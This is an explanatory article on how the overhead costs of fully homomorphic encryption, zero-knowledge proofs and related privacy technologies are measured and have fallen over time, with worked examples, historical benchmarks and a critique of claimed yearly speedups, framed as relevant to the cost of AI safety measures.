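# How the costs of privacy and security technologies have fallen, and what this suggests about expensive AI safety measures

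## What an overhead factor is and how it is measured

Fully homomorphic encryption, zero-knowledge proofs, secure multiparty computation, differential privacy and formal verification use mathematics to protect data or software where people would otherwise have to trust a company, an official or a programmer. In the early years of some of these technologies, a protected calculation took thousands or even millions of times as long as an ordinary one. The question is whether such large overheads fall far enough for people to use the protection, or whether people give it up. The answer is relevant to artificial intelligence because many proposed AI safety measures are also expensive, and some of their supporters hope the expense will shrink.

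### What the five technologies do

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer run any calculation on data without decrypting it. This allows people to use someone else's computer without letting its owner see their data. They send the data encrypted, and only they can decrypt the answer. iPhones use a limited version of FHE to look up an unknown caller in an outside company's directory without revealing the number to that company.

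A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a phone wallet can use one to show a website that its owner is over eighteen without revealing their date of birth. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes such a proof as a replacement for a trusted third party who receives someone's data, checks it and vouches for it to anyone who asks. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly) that is one of the main testing grounds for these proofs. A SNARK is a related kind of proof that shows a computer carried out a calculation correctly. It is short and quick to check, and may also be zero-knowledge. A zkVM proves that ordinary programs ran correctly, so programmers don't have to design a special circuit for each one.

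Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. It suits organisations that would all gain from pooling their data but cannot or will not share it. Employers in Boston, for example, have used it to measure the city's gender pay gap without disclosing their payrolls.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Statisticians usually meet the limit by adding random noise to the result. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to the 2020 census tables to make it hard to trace a small area's figures back to a single household.

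Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. People use it when a bug would do serious harm. Google's Chrome browser, for instance, contains verified code for some of the arithmetic behind secure web connections.

### The measures

The overhead factor of a protection is the cost of a task with the protection divided by its cost without it. A factor of 1 means that the protection adds no cost. The excess cost is the factor minus 1, so a protection that slows a program by 10% has a factor of 1.1 and an excess cost of 0.1. The two numbers are practically the same when the factor is large, but not when it is close to 1. If engineers cut a slowdown from 10% to 1%, the factor falls only from 1.1 to 1.01, while the excess cost falls tenfold.

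The baseline is the unprotected version of the task, run on stated hardware, with which one compares the protected version. Amortised cost is the time or other resources used per item when a system processes many items together and they share the same setup. In *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026), Jeremy Kun, an engineer at Google, describes running a fraud-detection model on an encrypted record of a card transaction. Configuring the encryption library took about 2.2 seconds, preparing the model 0.6 seconds and running it 2.0 seconds. Checking one transaction therefore takes about 4.8 seconds, but the first two steps need to run only once, so the average time over thousands of transactions approaches 2.0 seconds.

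Utility cost is the accuracy or usefulness lost because of a protection, as distinct from time or money. In Kun's demonstration, the encrypted run had lost about two bits of numerical precision by the end, though the model still gave the right answer. For AI systems, the corresponding term is the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is the extra money, time or lost capability that comes with making a system safe. This term combines quantities that the other measures separate, so a safety tax of "5%" means little unless one knows what it is a percentage of.

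### Costs in different currencies

The overhead of FHE and SNARKs is mostly extra computation. For FHE, Kun estimated in 2024 that a single logic gate, the simplest step a circuit can perform, took about a millisecond under encryption, while an ordinary processor instruction took about a nanosecond. A program translated gate by gate would therefore run at least a million times slower. FHE also makes data larger. In one scheme, an encrypted integer takes up about 25 kilobytes. Other schemes pack 16,000 or more integers into a ciphertext of similar size, but the server then needs special keys that can take up tens of gigabytes.

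SNARKs add computation in two stages, as Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, explains in *Measuring SNARK performance*. (The article was published by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.) Software first rewrites the program as a circuit, and evaluating the circuit takes F times as much work as running the program. Producing the proof then takes B times as much work as evaluating the circuit. The overhead factor is F × B. When Thaler wrote, F and B could both be near 1,000, which makes the overhead factor about a million.

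The overhead of MPC comes mostly from communication. Suppose a protocol needs a hundred rounds of messages, and each round must arrive before the next can start. Between machines in one data centre, where a round might take half a millisecond, the messages add 50 milliseconds. Between continents, at 100 milliseconds a round, they add ten seconds. The machines do the same computation in both cases, but for a task that takes one millisecond unprotected, the overhead factor is about 50 within the data centre and about 10,000 between continents.

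Differential privacy adds almost no computing time, since adding noise to a count is trivial, but it makes the results less accurate. Under the standard method for counts, the noise has an average size of 1/epsilon, so an epsilon of 0.1 puts a count of people off by ten on average. That error is negligible for a city of a million, but it is a quarter of the population of a village of forty.

Formal verification requires expert labour before the program ever runs. If a programmer needs one week to write a piece of code and nine more to prove it correct, the overhead factor is 10 in labour but may well be 1 in running time. Spread over a billion runs, the nine extra weeks are negligible, but at least some of that work has to be redone whenever someone changes the code.

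### One program, many factors

Even within a single currency the factor depends on choices that have nothing to do with the protection. Take an invented program that needs one millisecond on one core of a sixteen-core machine, and a protected version that needs four seconds on the same core. Suppose further that:

- the protected version divides evenly across all sixteen cores, while a single run of the plain one is too short to divide;
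- the protected version can process 1,000 inputs together in the same four seconds, and the plain one can process 1,000 together in a tenth of a second;
- a graphics processor (GPU) finishes one protected run in 20 milliseconds, and renting it costs $3 an hour against 3 cents for a core.

| Comparison | Unprotected | Protected | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, one core each | 1 ms | 4 s | 4,000 |
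| One run, sixteen cores available | 1 ms | 0.25 s | 250 |
| Runs per second, all sixteen cores busy | 16,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Time per input, only the protected version in batches | 1 ms | 4 ms | 4 |
| Time per input, both in batches | 0.1 ms | 4 ms | 40 |
| One run, one core against a GPU, by time | 1 ms | 20 ms | 20 |
| A million runs, one core against a GPU, by price | $0.008 | $16.67 | 2,000 |

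Every row is true of the same two programs. The factors of 250, 4 and 20 look good because the protected version got extra cores, batching or a GPU that the baseline did not get or could not use. A customer waiting for one answer cares only about the delay, so 20 milliseconds against one is the right comparison for that customer, but it would mislead the person paying for the GPU.

Real measurements vary in the same way. The fraud model that Kun ran took about half a millisecond without encryption and roughly 4,000 times as long with it, on one thread of an ordinary processor. A larger model, which recommends items to users, took five minutes encrypted on one thread and 10 milliseconds unencrypted, a factor of 30,000. Kun's colleagues then ran the encrypted version on a GPU in about half a second, and the factor dropped to 50. Kun points out that the baseline was still the unencrypted run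 on the ordinary processor. At the rental prices in the invented example, a run that took 50 times as long would cost 5,000 times as much. The figures also leave out network delay and the keys that each user must generate and upload.

For SNARKs, the overhead factor also depends on whether the proof is compared with the work of one computer or of the whole network, since the point of the proof is often to save other people work. *Benchmarking zkVMs for Ethereum* (Hagopian, 2025) explains that every Ethereum node today re-runs each block of transactions to check it, whereas with proofs one machine would do the heavy work and the rest would check the result in a couple of milliseconds. Suppose 10,000 computers would otherwise each spend one second checking a block, for a total of 10,000 seconds of computing. A proof with a factor of 4,000 takes 4,000 seconds to make and, at two milliseconds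 per computer, 20 seconds in total to check. That is about 4,000 times the work of one computer checking the block itself, but less than half the work of the whole network doing so.

The factor also varies from program to program. Ordinary processors are very good at the bit-by-bit operations used in hashing (boiling data down to a short fingerprint), but many proof systems handle them inefficiently because those systems calculate with a different kind of number. Many public claims about zkVM speed rest on toy programs, such as Fibonacci calculators, which Hagopian therefore rejects as a guide to Ethereum's needs. In FHE, the factor also depends on how the program branches and loops. Kun explains that an encrypted program must compute every branch and run every loop to its maximum length, because stopping early on an easy input would leak something about that input. If the invented program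 usually takes one millisecond but could take ten, the encrypted version always has to do ten milliseconds' worth of the original work.

### Buterin's proposal

Developers have often reported the speed of cryptographic systems in operations per second. On 18 October 2025, Buterin asked on X that people working on zero-knowledge proofs and FHE instead give the ratio of "time to compute in-cryptography vs time to compute raw" (quoted in Coinpedia's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes New Way to Measure Ethereum's Crypto Performance*, 2025). The reasoning was that a developer usually knows how long a program already takes and can multiply that time by the ratio, while a figure in operations per second helps only if the developer also knows how many operations the program will need.

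PANews' *Vitalik called on ZK and FHE developers to display overhead* (2025) reports Buterin's caveat that the ratio still depends somewhat on the machine. Running a program and proving it involve different kinds of operation, which use memory differently and benefit differently from parallel hardware. In the invented example, a chip that can apply one instruction to many numbers at once might cut the plain run to a quarter of a millisecond and leave the protected run unchanged, which would raise the factor from 4,000 to 16,000. Buterin still considered the ratio a good number, and for a rough estimate it probably is.

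The cryptography researcher Lukas Helminger asked which network and how many parties one should assume when applying the idea to FHE and MPC. According to Coinpedia, Buterin replied that FHE mostly runs on one machine, so the network hardly matters. That seems right, but it does not help with MPC, where the network can raise the factor from 50 to 10,000 and a ratio is close to meaningless without a stated network and number of parties. When Helminger added that a blockchain with many nodes could bring extra overhead, Buterin agreed but held that running time in the deployed setting still gave the clearest picture.

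### A falling price and a falling ratio

The cost of a protected task is the factor multiplied by the cost of the unprotected task, so it can fall when either one falls. If the invented program moves to a processor that is ten times as fast and rents for the same price, the unprotected run takes 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1, and the protected run takes 0.4 seconds instead of four. The protected run now costs a tenth as much, but the factor is still 4,000 because the protection itself has not improved. The protection may come into use anyway, because people will accept a delay of 0.4 seconds in places where they would not wait four.

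Whether the absolute cost or the overhead ratio matters more depends on who is choosing. A hospital with a fixed set of records to protect needs to know the absolute cost. A company whose rivals do without the protection also has to consider the ratio, because cheaper hardware lowers its rivals' costs too, and they can spend the savings on doing more. An AI developer who pays a safety tax that competitors avoid is in much the same position.

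For Ethereum, the overhead factor in dollars is very different from the factor in processor cycles. In a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, Thaler examines the claim that proving all of Ethereum's activity costs less than a million dollars a year, a small sum for a network that secures hundreds of billions. The computing that a full node does to process that activity is worth only about $25 a year, so the factor in dollars could be as high as 40,000. Thaler put the factor in processor cycles near one million. Much of the difference comes from GPUs and hand-built circuits for common operations, which by Thaler's estimate can together easily make a system 50 times faster. Any proof system can use them, and a worse system that does will beat a better one that doesn't. Thaler would therefore measure zkVMs on a single processor thread, without GPUs or hand-built circuits.

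The price has since dropped steeply, but published estimates of the drop differ widely. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, written for the Ethereum Foundation in December 2025, Kadianakis (2025) reported that the cost of proving had fallen 45-fold and the delay had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds. That same month, Ethproofs (2025), a team at the foundation that tracks these proofs, reported both a 15-fold fall in cost and a fall from $1.69 to under a penny per proof, which is at least 169-fold. It also reported that most teams had cut the time on a single GPU from 16 minutes to under 60 seconds, which suggests that a good part of the improvement to 16 seconds came from using more GPUs at once. None of these figures compares proving with ordinary execution.

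Ethproofs no longer trusted its dollar figures because they relied on outdated cloud prices and on assumptions that nobody could check. It decided to price all proofs at one fixed hourly rate for a single model of GPU, and to use energy per proof as its main measure, calculated as the number of GPUs times their rated power times the proving time. Energy per proof doesn't depend on cloud prices, but it is still an absolute amount, so a more efficient chip would lower it even if the overhead factor stayed the same.

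## Fully homomorphic encryption: from half an hour per bit to encrypted language models

FHE is slow because every encrypted value contains a small random error, called noise, which grows with each calculation. Once the noise gets too large, the owner of the data can no longer decrypt the answer correctly. Much of the work in FHE goes into slowing this growth or undoing it, and many of the speedups since 2011 came from methods that do this with less computation.

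### Why the noise is so expensive

In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (2010), Craig Gentry explains the problem using a scheme that involves only whole numbers. The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit, the owner picks a small random number, even for a 0 and odd for a 1, and adds a random multiple of p. To decrypt, the owner divides by p and checks whether the remainder is even or odd. The small number is the noise. Without it, encryptions of 0 would be exact multiples of p, and anyone who had a few could find p as their greatest common divisor.

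Suppose p is 1,001, which is far too small to be secure but makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Two encryptions of 1 might be 5 + 37 × 1,001 = 37,042 and 7 + 52 × 1,001 = 52,059. Their sum is 89,101, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by p. Because 12 is even, the sum decrypts to 0, the "exclusive or" of 1 and 1. Their product is 1,928,369,478, which leaves an odd remainder, 35, so it decrypts to 1, which is 1 AND 1. These two operations are enough to build any calculation, and the computer doing them never needs the key.

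But the multiplication has increased the noise from 5 and 7 to 35. If the computer now multiplies the product by itself, the noise becomes 1,225, which is larger than p. The remainder is 224, an even number, so the owner decrypts a 0 where the right answer is 1. The first multiplication also doubled the length of the ciphertext, from five digits to ten.

Adding two values that each have 100 bits of noise gives a result with about 101 bits, while multiplying them gives 200. A larger key leaves room for more noise, but the ciphertexts must then also be larger to keep the scheme secure. In Gentry's example setting, a security level of 100 means 100 bits of fresh noise, a key of 10,000 bits and ciphertexts of about ten billion bits. Encrypting a single bit therefore takes more than a gigabyte, and the scheme allows only about six successive multiplications.

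Bootstrapping gets around this limit. Decryption removes noise, but the server doing the calculation must not have the key. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (2009), Gentry proposed giving the server an encrypted copy of the key, which it uses to carry out the decryption procedure as one more encrypted calculation. The result is a new encryption of the same bit, with only the noise that the decryption procedure added. If that noise leaves room for at least one more operation, the server can alternate between computing and bootstrapping indefinitely.

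Gentry compares this to a jeweller whose workers handle gold inside locked gloveboxes, with gloves that stiffen after a minute. When the gloves stiffen, the worker puts the box inside a second one that already contains the first box's key, unlocks the first box there and continues working. The drawback is that decryption, which normally takes almost no time, has to run under encryption repeatedly throughout the program.

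One can also avoid bootstrapping by choosing ciphertexts large enough for the whole calculation. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chillotti, 2025) recommends this for programs with few multiplications in a row. With more multiplications in a row, the ciphertexts must be larger and every step becomes slower, until bootstrapping is faster. Bootstrapping is also necessary when nobody knows in advance how many multiplications in a row the program will need.

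### From 30 minutes to 7.5 milliseconds

Gentry's 2009 scheme could not quite evaluate its own decryption procedure, which needed too many multiplications. Gentry "squashed" the procedure by publishing a disguised hint about the secret key, so that much of the work could be done beforehand. In 2010, Smart and Vercauteren tried to implement a version of the scheme, but their software could not generate keys for lattices (the grids of points on which the scheme's security rests) with more than 2,048 dimensions. They estimated that they would need about 130 million.

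Gentry and Halevi (2011), in *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*, implemented the complete scheme. They generated keys much faster and simplified the squashed decryption to a polynomial of degree 15, where Smart and Vercauteren had expected a few hundred. Each bootstrap refreshed one bit, which took 30 seconds at their small setting and 30 minutes at their largest, which had 32,768 dimensions and a public key of 2.3 gigabytes. By their own "rather crude" analysis, 8,192 dimensions might already have been secure enough. The half-hour figure is therefore a cautious starting point, and measuring from it makes later improvement look somewhat faster.

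The next schemes, BGV in 2011 and BFV in 2012, controlled the noise better. In BGV, the server scales the ciphertext down after each multiplication, so each multiplication uses up a fixed part of the noise budget instead of doubling the number of noisy bits. Both schemes can also pack many values into "slots" in one ciphertext, so that a single operation acts on all of them. Lu's *Is Fully Homomorphic Encryption Ready for Now?* gives 163 seconds for this generation. *FHEW* (Ducas and Micciancio, 2015) puts bootstrapping at about six minutes in HElib, then the latest software library of this type.

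Ducas and Micciancio's own scheme, FHEW, refreshed a single bit in about half a second on a personal computer (Lu gives 0.69 seconds). They gave up packing and refreshed one bit at a time, after every logic gate. They used a kind of ciphertext whose noise grows slowly over a long chain of multiplications, so the decryption procedure could run with much smaller numbers. The comparison with HElib is a bit unfair, because HElib could refresh a whole vector of values in its six minutes, but FHEW was hundreds of times faster at refreshing a single bit.

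TFHE, which Chillotti and three colleagues introduced in 2016, cut the time to 52 milliseconds. In this family of schemes, decryption means taking a number from the ciphertext, subtracting some of the ciphertext's other numbers (the bits of the key determine which ones) and rounding the result. TFHE does the rounding with a lookup table, stored as the coefficients of a polynomial:

1. The server rotates the table by the first number.
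2. For each bit of the key, it rotates the table further if the bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. The bit is encrypted, so the server cannot tell which of the two happened.
3. The correct entry is now at the front of the table, and the server extracts it as a fresh ciphertext.

Each of the rotations in step 2 uses a kind of multiplication that takes less computation than the one in FHEW. According to FHE.org's *History of FHE*, the improvements also shrank the bootstrapping key from about a gigabyte to tens of megabytes. Since the table can hold the values of any function, the server can apply a function and remove the noise at the same time, though this is efficient only for messages of fewer than about ten bits. According to Lu, later researchers reduced the time for one gate to 3.8 milliseconds in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025. They did this by needing fewer polynomial multiplications,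 using processor instructions that handle several numbers at once, and tracking the noise more carefully so that smaller ciphertexts sufficed.

CKKS appeared at about the same time as TFHE but packed as many values as possible into each ciphertext. It works with approximate numbers and treats the noise as rounding error. This suits statistics and neural networks, where the fifth decimal place rarely matters. Bootstrapping was slow at first, taking 139.8 seconds in Lu's timeline.

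Much of the later speedup for CKKS came from graphics processors (GPUs). *Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Inference via GPU-Accelerated Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes a GPU extension of a popular library that made bootstrapping roughly 200 times faster. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, then cut bootstrapping time to 7.5 milliseconds using several GPUs. They found that a basic FHE operation keeps a GPU busy for only five to ten microseconds, so the chip wastes much of its time starting new jobs and moving data. Their compiler merges many small operations into larger ones and divides the work among the GPUs. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, report that Cerium takes 19.5 milliseconds on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. Their own system takes 19.0 milliseconds on a consumer card, the RTX 5090.

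### Is it really seven or eight times faster every year?

The speakers behind Real World Crypto's *Real-Time FHE Applications and the Era of Encrypted AI* (2026) claimed that FHE has become seven times faster every year since 2011, "even without customized hardware". *Four Generations of Homomorphic Encryption And An Eight-fold Improvement Each Year* attributes an even higher rate to Gentry, who gave it in a talk in 2021 and tied it to CKKS. Over 14 years, a sevenfold yearly improvement would multiply to about 680 billion, and an eightfold one to 4.4 trillion. The recorded times give much lower rates:

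| What took the time | Start | End | Total factor | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bootstrap, any scheme | 30 min (2011) | 7.5 ms (2025) | 240,000 | 2.4 |
| One bootstrap of a single bit | 30 min (2011) | 1.8 ms (2025) | 1,000,000 | 2.7 |
| One bootstrap, per packed number | 30 min (2011) | 0.23 µs (2025) | 7.9 billion | 5.1 |
| One CKKS bootstrap | 139.8 s (2017) | 7.5 ms (2025) | 18,600 | 3.4 |

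The third row shows the effect of packing. A CKKS ciphertext of the usual size holds up to 32,768 numbers. If every slot is used, 7.5 milliseconds per ciphertext works out to 0.23 microseconds per number, and the yearly rate rises from 2.4 to 5.1.

That still leaves a factor of 86 between the record and the sevenfold claim, but most ways of closing it lie in the ciphertexts themselves. A CKKS number holds more than the one bit of 2011. The encrypted language model in Park, Park and colleagues' *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026), for instance, works with about 12 bits of precision. In the main part of one step, it also performs eight multiplications in a row without bootstrapping, while the 2011 scheme needed a bootstrap after each. Multiplying by 12 and by 8 brings the rate to just over seven. The speakers may have counted differently, but it seems they could only have reached their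 number with some measure of total throughput.

Throughput is a fair measure for a neural network, which has thousands of numbers to put in the slots. Someone who wants to compare just two encrypted numbers would leave the other slots empty and get a rate closer to the 2.7 in the second row.

The last row is the best test of the eightfold claim. Improving eightfold every year from 2017 to 2025 would give a total improvement of 16.8 million times, about 900 times the recorded fall. Packing could explain the difference only if the 2017 run filled fewer than 40 slots and the 2025 run filled all of them. But Gentry made the claim in 2021, so the rate may have been higher in the early years and slowed since.

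Better hardware also accounts for part of the fall. Gentry and Halevi used one ordinary processor, while Jayashankar and colleagues used several GPUs. If moving to GPUs accounts for a factor of 200, the remaining improvement is 1,200-fold rather than 240,000-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. GPUs also speed up unencrypted neural networks, so this part of the gain reduces the price and the delay more than the overhead factor. The fall to 1.8 milliseconds for a single bit is more impressive because it happened on ordinary processors.

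### Encrypted language models

A language model is about the hardest program anyone has seriously tried to run under FHE. It has dozens of layers, so the server must bootstrap many times. CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate the slots, so the server must approximate every other function with a polynomial, including softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound under which the polynomial's degree grows in proportion to the range of inputs it must cover. Language models produce a few values far larger than the rest, and covering them requires a high-degree polynomial for all the values.

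Memory is another obstacle. The server knows the model's weights, so it doesn't need to encrypt them, but it has to encode them as polynomials before it can multiply them with ciphertexts. Jayashankar and colleagues put the memory needed for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, at 112 terabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes without encryption. They reduced the 112 terabytes by a factor of more than 100 by exploiting repetition in the encoded weights.

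In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-2, a 2019 model that is small by current standards, under encryption on a GPU. They replaced its activation functions with polynomials and tested how far they could simplify these without losing accuracy. One pass through the model was over 200 times faster than on a CPU. Both runs were encrypted, so the speedup doesn't show how much slower the GPU run was than an unencrypted one.

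In January 2026, Park and colleagues applied fully homomorphic encryption to Llama-2-7B, keeping the computation manageable partly by encrypting only some of the input. Their system accepts up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which only the last 128 are encrypted. In their example, a user discusses tea houses in Taipei without encryption, then switches it on just before saying which street they will be on and when. The server processes the unencrypted part at normal speed, then the private part under encryption. They consider it impractical to encrypt everything.

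They also reduced the outliers without retraining the model. One method is to put a few fixed tokens in front of the prompt, which take on the extreme values. Another is to rotate the model's internal vectors so that a large value spreads over many positions. For example, a rotation can turn (0, 0, 0, 10) into (5, −5, −5, 5), which halves the range that the polynomial has to cover. Much of this rotation can go into the weights in advance, so it adds no computation at run time.

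Park and colleagues estimated that, on eight RTX 4090 consumer GPUs, the private part of the prompt would take 85 seconds to process and each output token would take 33 seconds. At that speed, generating a 100-token answer would take 55 minutes. They timed one of the model's 32 blocks, at 2.66 seconds for the prompt and 1.03 seconds per output token, and multiplied by 32. Their estimates exclude the step that picks the next token from the model's predictions.

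In slides from March 2026, Park et al. reported only 15 seconds for the first token and one second for each token after it, on eight RTX 5090s. They did not explain the improvement, but later measurements make it fairly believable, at least for the prompt. You et al. rebuilt a later version of the method for Llama-3-8B, which had run at almost exactly the same speed as Llama-2-7B in January. Their prompt took 35.5 seconds on eight RTX 4090s, so better software probably accounts for a 2.4-fold speedup, approximately. The newer cards add a further speedup of about 1.6 times, judging by how long You et al. needed to run a smaller model, BERT-Base, on each card. Together these would cut the earlier 85 seconds to about 22. That is still above 15, but close to the 20 seconds that Park et al. later reported on eight professional cards of the same generation as the 5090.

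The figure of one second per output token is harder to accept. It would be a 33-fold improvement in two months, and new cards explain less than a twofold speedup. It is also almost exactly the time a single block took in January, so it most likely covers only one block and should have been multiplied by 32. Until a full run confirms the one-second figure, 33 seconds is the safer estimate.

Other groups have since worked only on processing the prompt. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 134 seconds for Llama-3-8B in December 2025 and 43 seconds in the version they published the following autumn. Fan and colleagues ran all 32 blocks in sequence on one H100 in 366 seconds and released their code.

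| Work | Model | Hardware | Encrypted prompt | Each output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s |
| Park and colleagues, March 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 5090s | 15 s | 1 s (doubtful) |
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366 s | not reported |
| Jayashankar and colleagues, autumn 2026 | Llama-3-8B | several GPUs | 43 s | not reported |
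| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | not reported |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100s | 25.3 s | not reported |

Fan and colleagues used the same GPU and the same number of encrypted tokens as You and colleagues, yet the two teams' times differ almost fourfold, so better software can evidently still save a lot of time. Adding GPUs helps less, because it shortens the user's wait but raises the total cost. With eight H100s, You and colleagues got the answer 3.7 times sooner but used more than twice as much GPU time in total.

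Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *SoK* and found that encrypted inference takes roughly 10,000 times as long as unencrypted inference. The newest times fit that estimate. To process a 128-token prompt without encryption, an H100 has to read 16 gigabytes of weights, which takes about five milliseconds, and the whole job might take ten. The encrypted time of 94.5 seconds is about 9,000 times as long. A commercial service would probably face a wider gap in price, because it can read the weights once and use them for many unencrypted customers at the same time.

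Al Badawi and colleagues also found that only a fifth of the implementations ran a standard, unmodified model with the entire prompt encrypted. The rest had retrained the model, changed its design or left part of the prompt unencrypted. In their analysis, however, polynomial versions of unmodified models lost little accuracy, from tiny models up to Llama-3-8B. They conclude that the method works but remains impractical for many uses in which a person is waiting for the answer. All four work at Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data, so they had no obvious reason to understate how practical the method is.

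### Heracles, and a speedup that is not an overhead factor

The other hope for making FHE faster is a specialised chip. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds such chips through a programme called DPRIVE, which aims to run FHE several orders of magnitude faster than software on an ordinary processor. Intel's *Encrypted Computing* describes Heracles, the company's chip for the programme, which places many computing units next to the memory because FHE moves so much data. Intel demonstrated the chip in February 2026, after five years of work. On seven basic FHE operations, it ran 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon server processor. Techstrong.it and other trade outlets reported similar gains.

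In the live demonstration, a voter used an encrypted query to check that their ballot had been recorded correctly. According to daily.dev's summary of an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, this took 15 milliseconds on the Xeon and 14 microseconds on Heracles. At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take 17 days on the Xeon and 23 minutes on Heracles.

Intel's speedup of 5,000 compares two encrypted runs, whereas an overhead factor of 10,000 compares an encrypted run with an unencrypted one. Dividing one by the other therefore does not show that FHE is now nearly as fast as unencrypted computation. If the ballot check takes one microsecond on the Xeon without encryption, the overhead factor is 15,000 on the Xeon and 14 on Heracles. If it takes a tenth of a microsecond, the factors are 150,000 and 140. The speedup is the same in both cases, so it does not determine the overhead. Even the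 factor of 14 would compare a specialised chip with a general one, and Intel's seven operations are only the building blocks of a program.

The four-orders-of-magnitude gap for language models is between encrypted and unencrypted models that both run on GPUs, so a chip's speedup over a Xeon doesn't shrink the gap by the same factor. A new chip would have to beat the GPUs that already run encrypted models, and GPUs have caught up considerably with specialized chips. Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium with published designs for three FHE accelerators, not including Heracles. Cerium matched one of them, and the fastest, a multi-chip design, was only 4.4 times faster than Cerium.

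## Zero-knowledge and succinct proofs: from millions of times slower to thousands

FHE hides a customer's data from the server, but it does not show that the server ran the right program. A SNARK does, and anyone can check it quickly, but making the proof is slow. In 2013, one of the first practical systems took up to about three million times as long to prove a program's result as to run the program. By 2026, a zkVM called Jolt had reduced this factor to between 10,000 and 24,000 on a laptop's processor.

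### How a computation becomes a proof

Suppose a program starts with 2 and squares it twice, which gives 16. The prover is the computer that makes the proof, and the verifier is the computer that checks it.

1. The prover runs the program and records every intermediate value: 2, 4, 16.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through the record. Here T(x) = 5x² − 13x + 10 works, because T(1) = 2, T(2) = 4 and T(3) = 16. If each value is the square of the one before, T(x + 1) − T(x)² must be zero at x = 1 and x = 2. That is true exactly when some polynomial H satisfies T(x + 1) − T(x)² = (x − 1)(x − 2)H(x). In this case H(x) = −25x² + 55x − 49.
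3. The prover commits to T and H by sending a short fingerprint of each, and cannot change them afterwards.
4. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and asks for T(10), T(11) and H(10). The prover answers 380, 472 and −1,999, with evidence that these values match the fingerprints. The verifier works out 472 − 380² and 9 × 8 × (−1,999). Both come to −143,928, so the proof passes.

The verifier also checks that T(1) is the right input and T(3) the claimed output.

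Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the answer is 17. Then no H makes the two sides the same polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree four can agree at no more than four points. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, or in a similar finite number system, so the verifier can choose from about 2¹²⁸ numbers. The prover's chance of passing is therefore at most about four in 2¹²⁸. For a program with a million steps, the degree is in the millions, which is still tiny next to 2¹²⁸, and the verifier checks only a few values.

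In most deployed systems, the prover computes the "random" number by hashing its own commitments, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The prover can then make the proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

The prover has to record, encode and commit to the whole computation. *Pinocchio* (Parno, Howell and colleagues, 2013) reports timings for the separate operations, in which the cryptographic ones took about a thousand times as long as plain arithmetic on the same large numbers. Even that arithmetic is slow, because multiplying two such numbers takes at least ten of a processor's own multiplications, according to Thaler's 2022 article for a16z crypto.

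Operations other than addition and multiplication take even more work. To compare two numbers, for example, the circuit usually has to split them into bits. The prover can sometimes avoid this work by supplying a hint. For 17 divided by 5, it supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 2, and the circuit checks that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 instead of doing the division.

Hiding the prover's data adds almost no proving time. Parno and colleagues made their proofs zero-knowledge by adding random multiples of one polynomial, which lengthened proving by 0.1% in one of their tests. Many systems leave this step out. a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)* points out that people often say "ZK proof" when they mean a short proof that may hide nothing.

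### The early systems

The theory is much older than the software. Walfish and Blumberg (2015), in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, report that a direct implementation of the proof methods from the early 1990s would have needed thousands of years to produce and check a single proof, and more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe. Better theory from about 2007, followed by several years of engineering, made some of these methods a trillion times faster.

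Walfish and Blumberg's group re-implemented the main systems and ran them on the same machines. Their main test was multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices, which took 3.5 milliseconds without a proof. Checking a proof took 10 to 36 milliseconds in the seven systems whose running times were low enough to plot, so multiplying the matrices directly was faster. Checking saved time only compared with a slower baseline, which used extended-precision arithmetic and took 103 milliseconds.

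Those times also leave out setup, which the verifier had to spread over many runs of the same program. With TinyRAM, the most general system, the verifier saved time overall only after 265 million runs. Walfish and Blumberg called the systems "basically toys" and the prover's overhead of several orders of magnitude "terrible". The exception was a protocol by Thaler for very regular calculations, in which the prover took only 10 to 100 times as long as the plain program.

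Pinocchio, one of the systems they tested, shows how widely the factor can vary within a single system. Parno and colleagues compiled ordinary C programs both into circuits and into normal executables, then ran both on one core of a laptop. Dividing their proving times by their native times gives these factors for the largest inputs in their results:

| Program | Without proof | With proof | Overhead factor |
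|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed matrix times a vector | 12.4 ms | 0.9 s | 73 |
| Polynomial in several variables | 12.9 ms | 712 s | 55,000 |
| Product of two matrices | 15.5 ms | 1,128 s | 73,000 |
| Finding a pattern in an image | 0.4 ms | 144 s | about 360,000 |
| Simulation of a gas | 0.4 ms | 166 s | about 400,000 |
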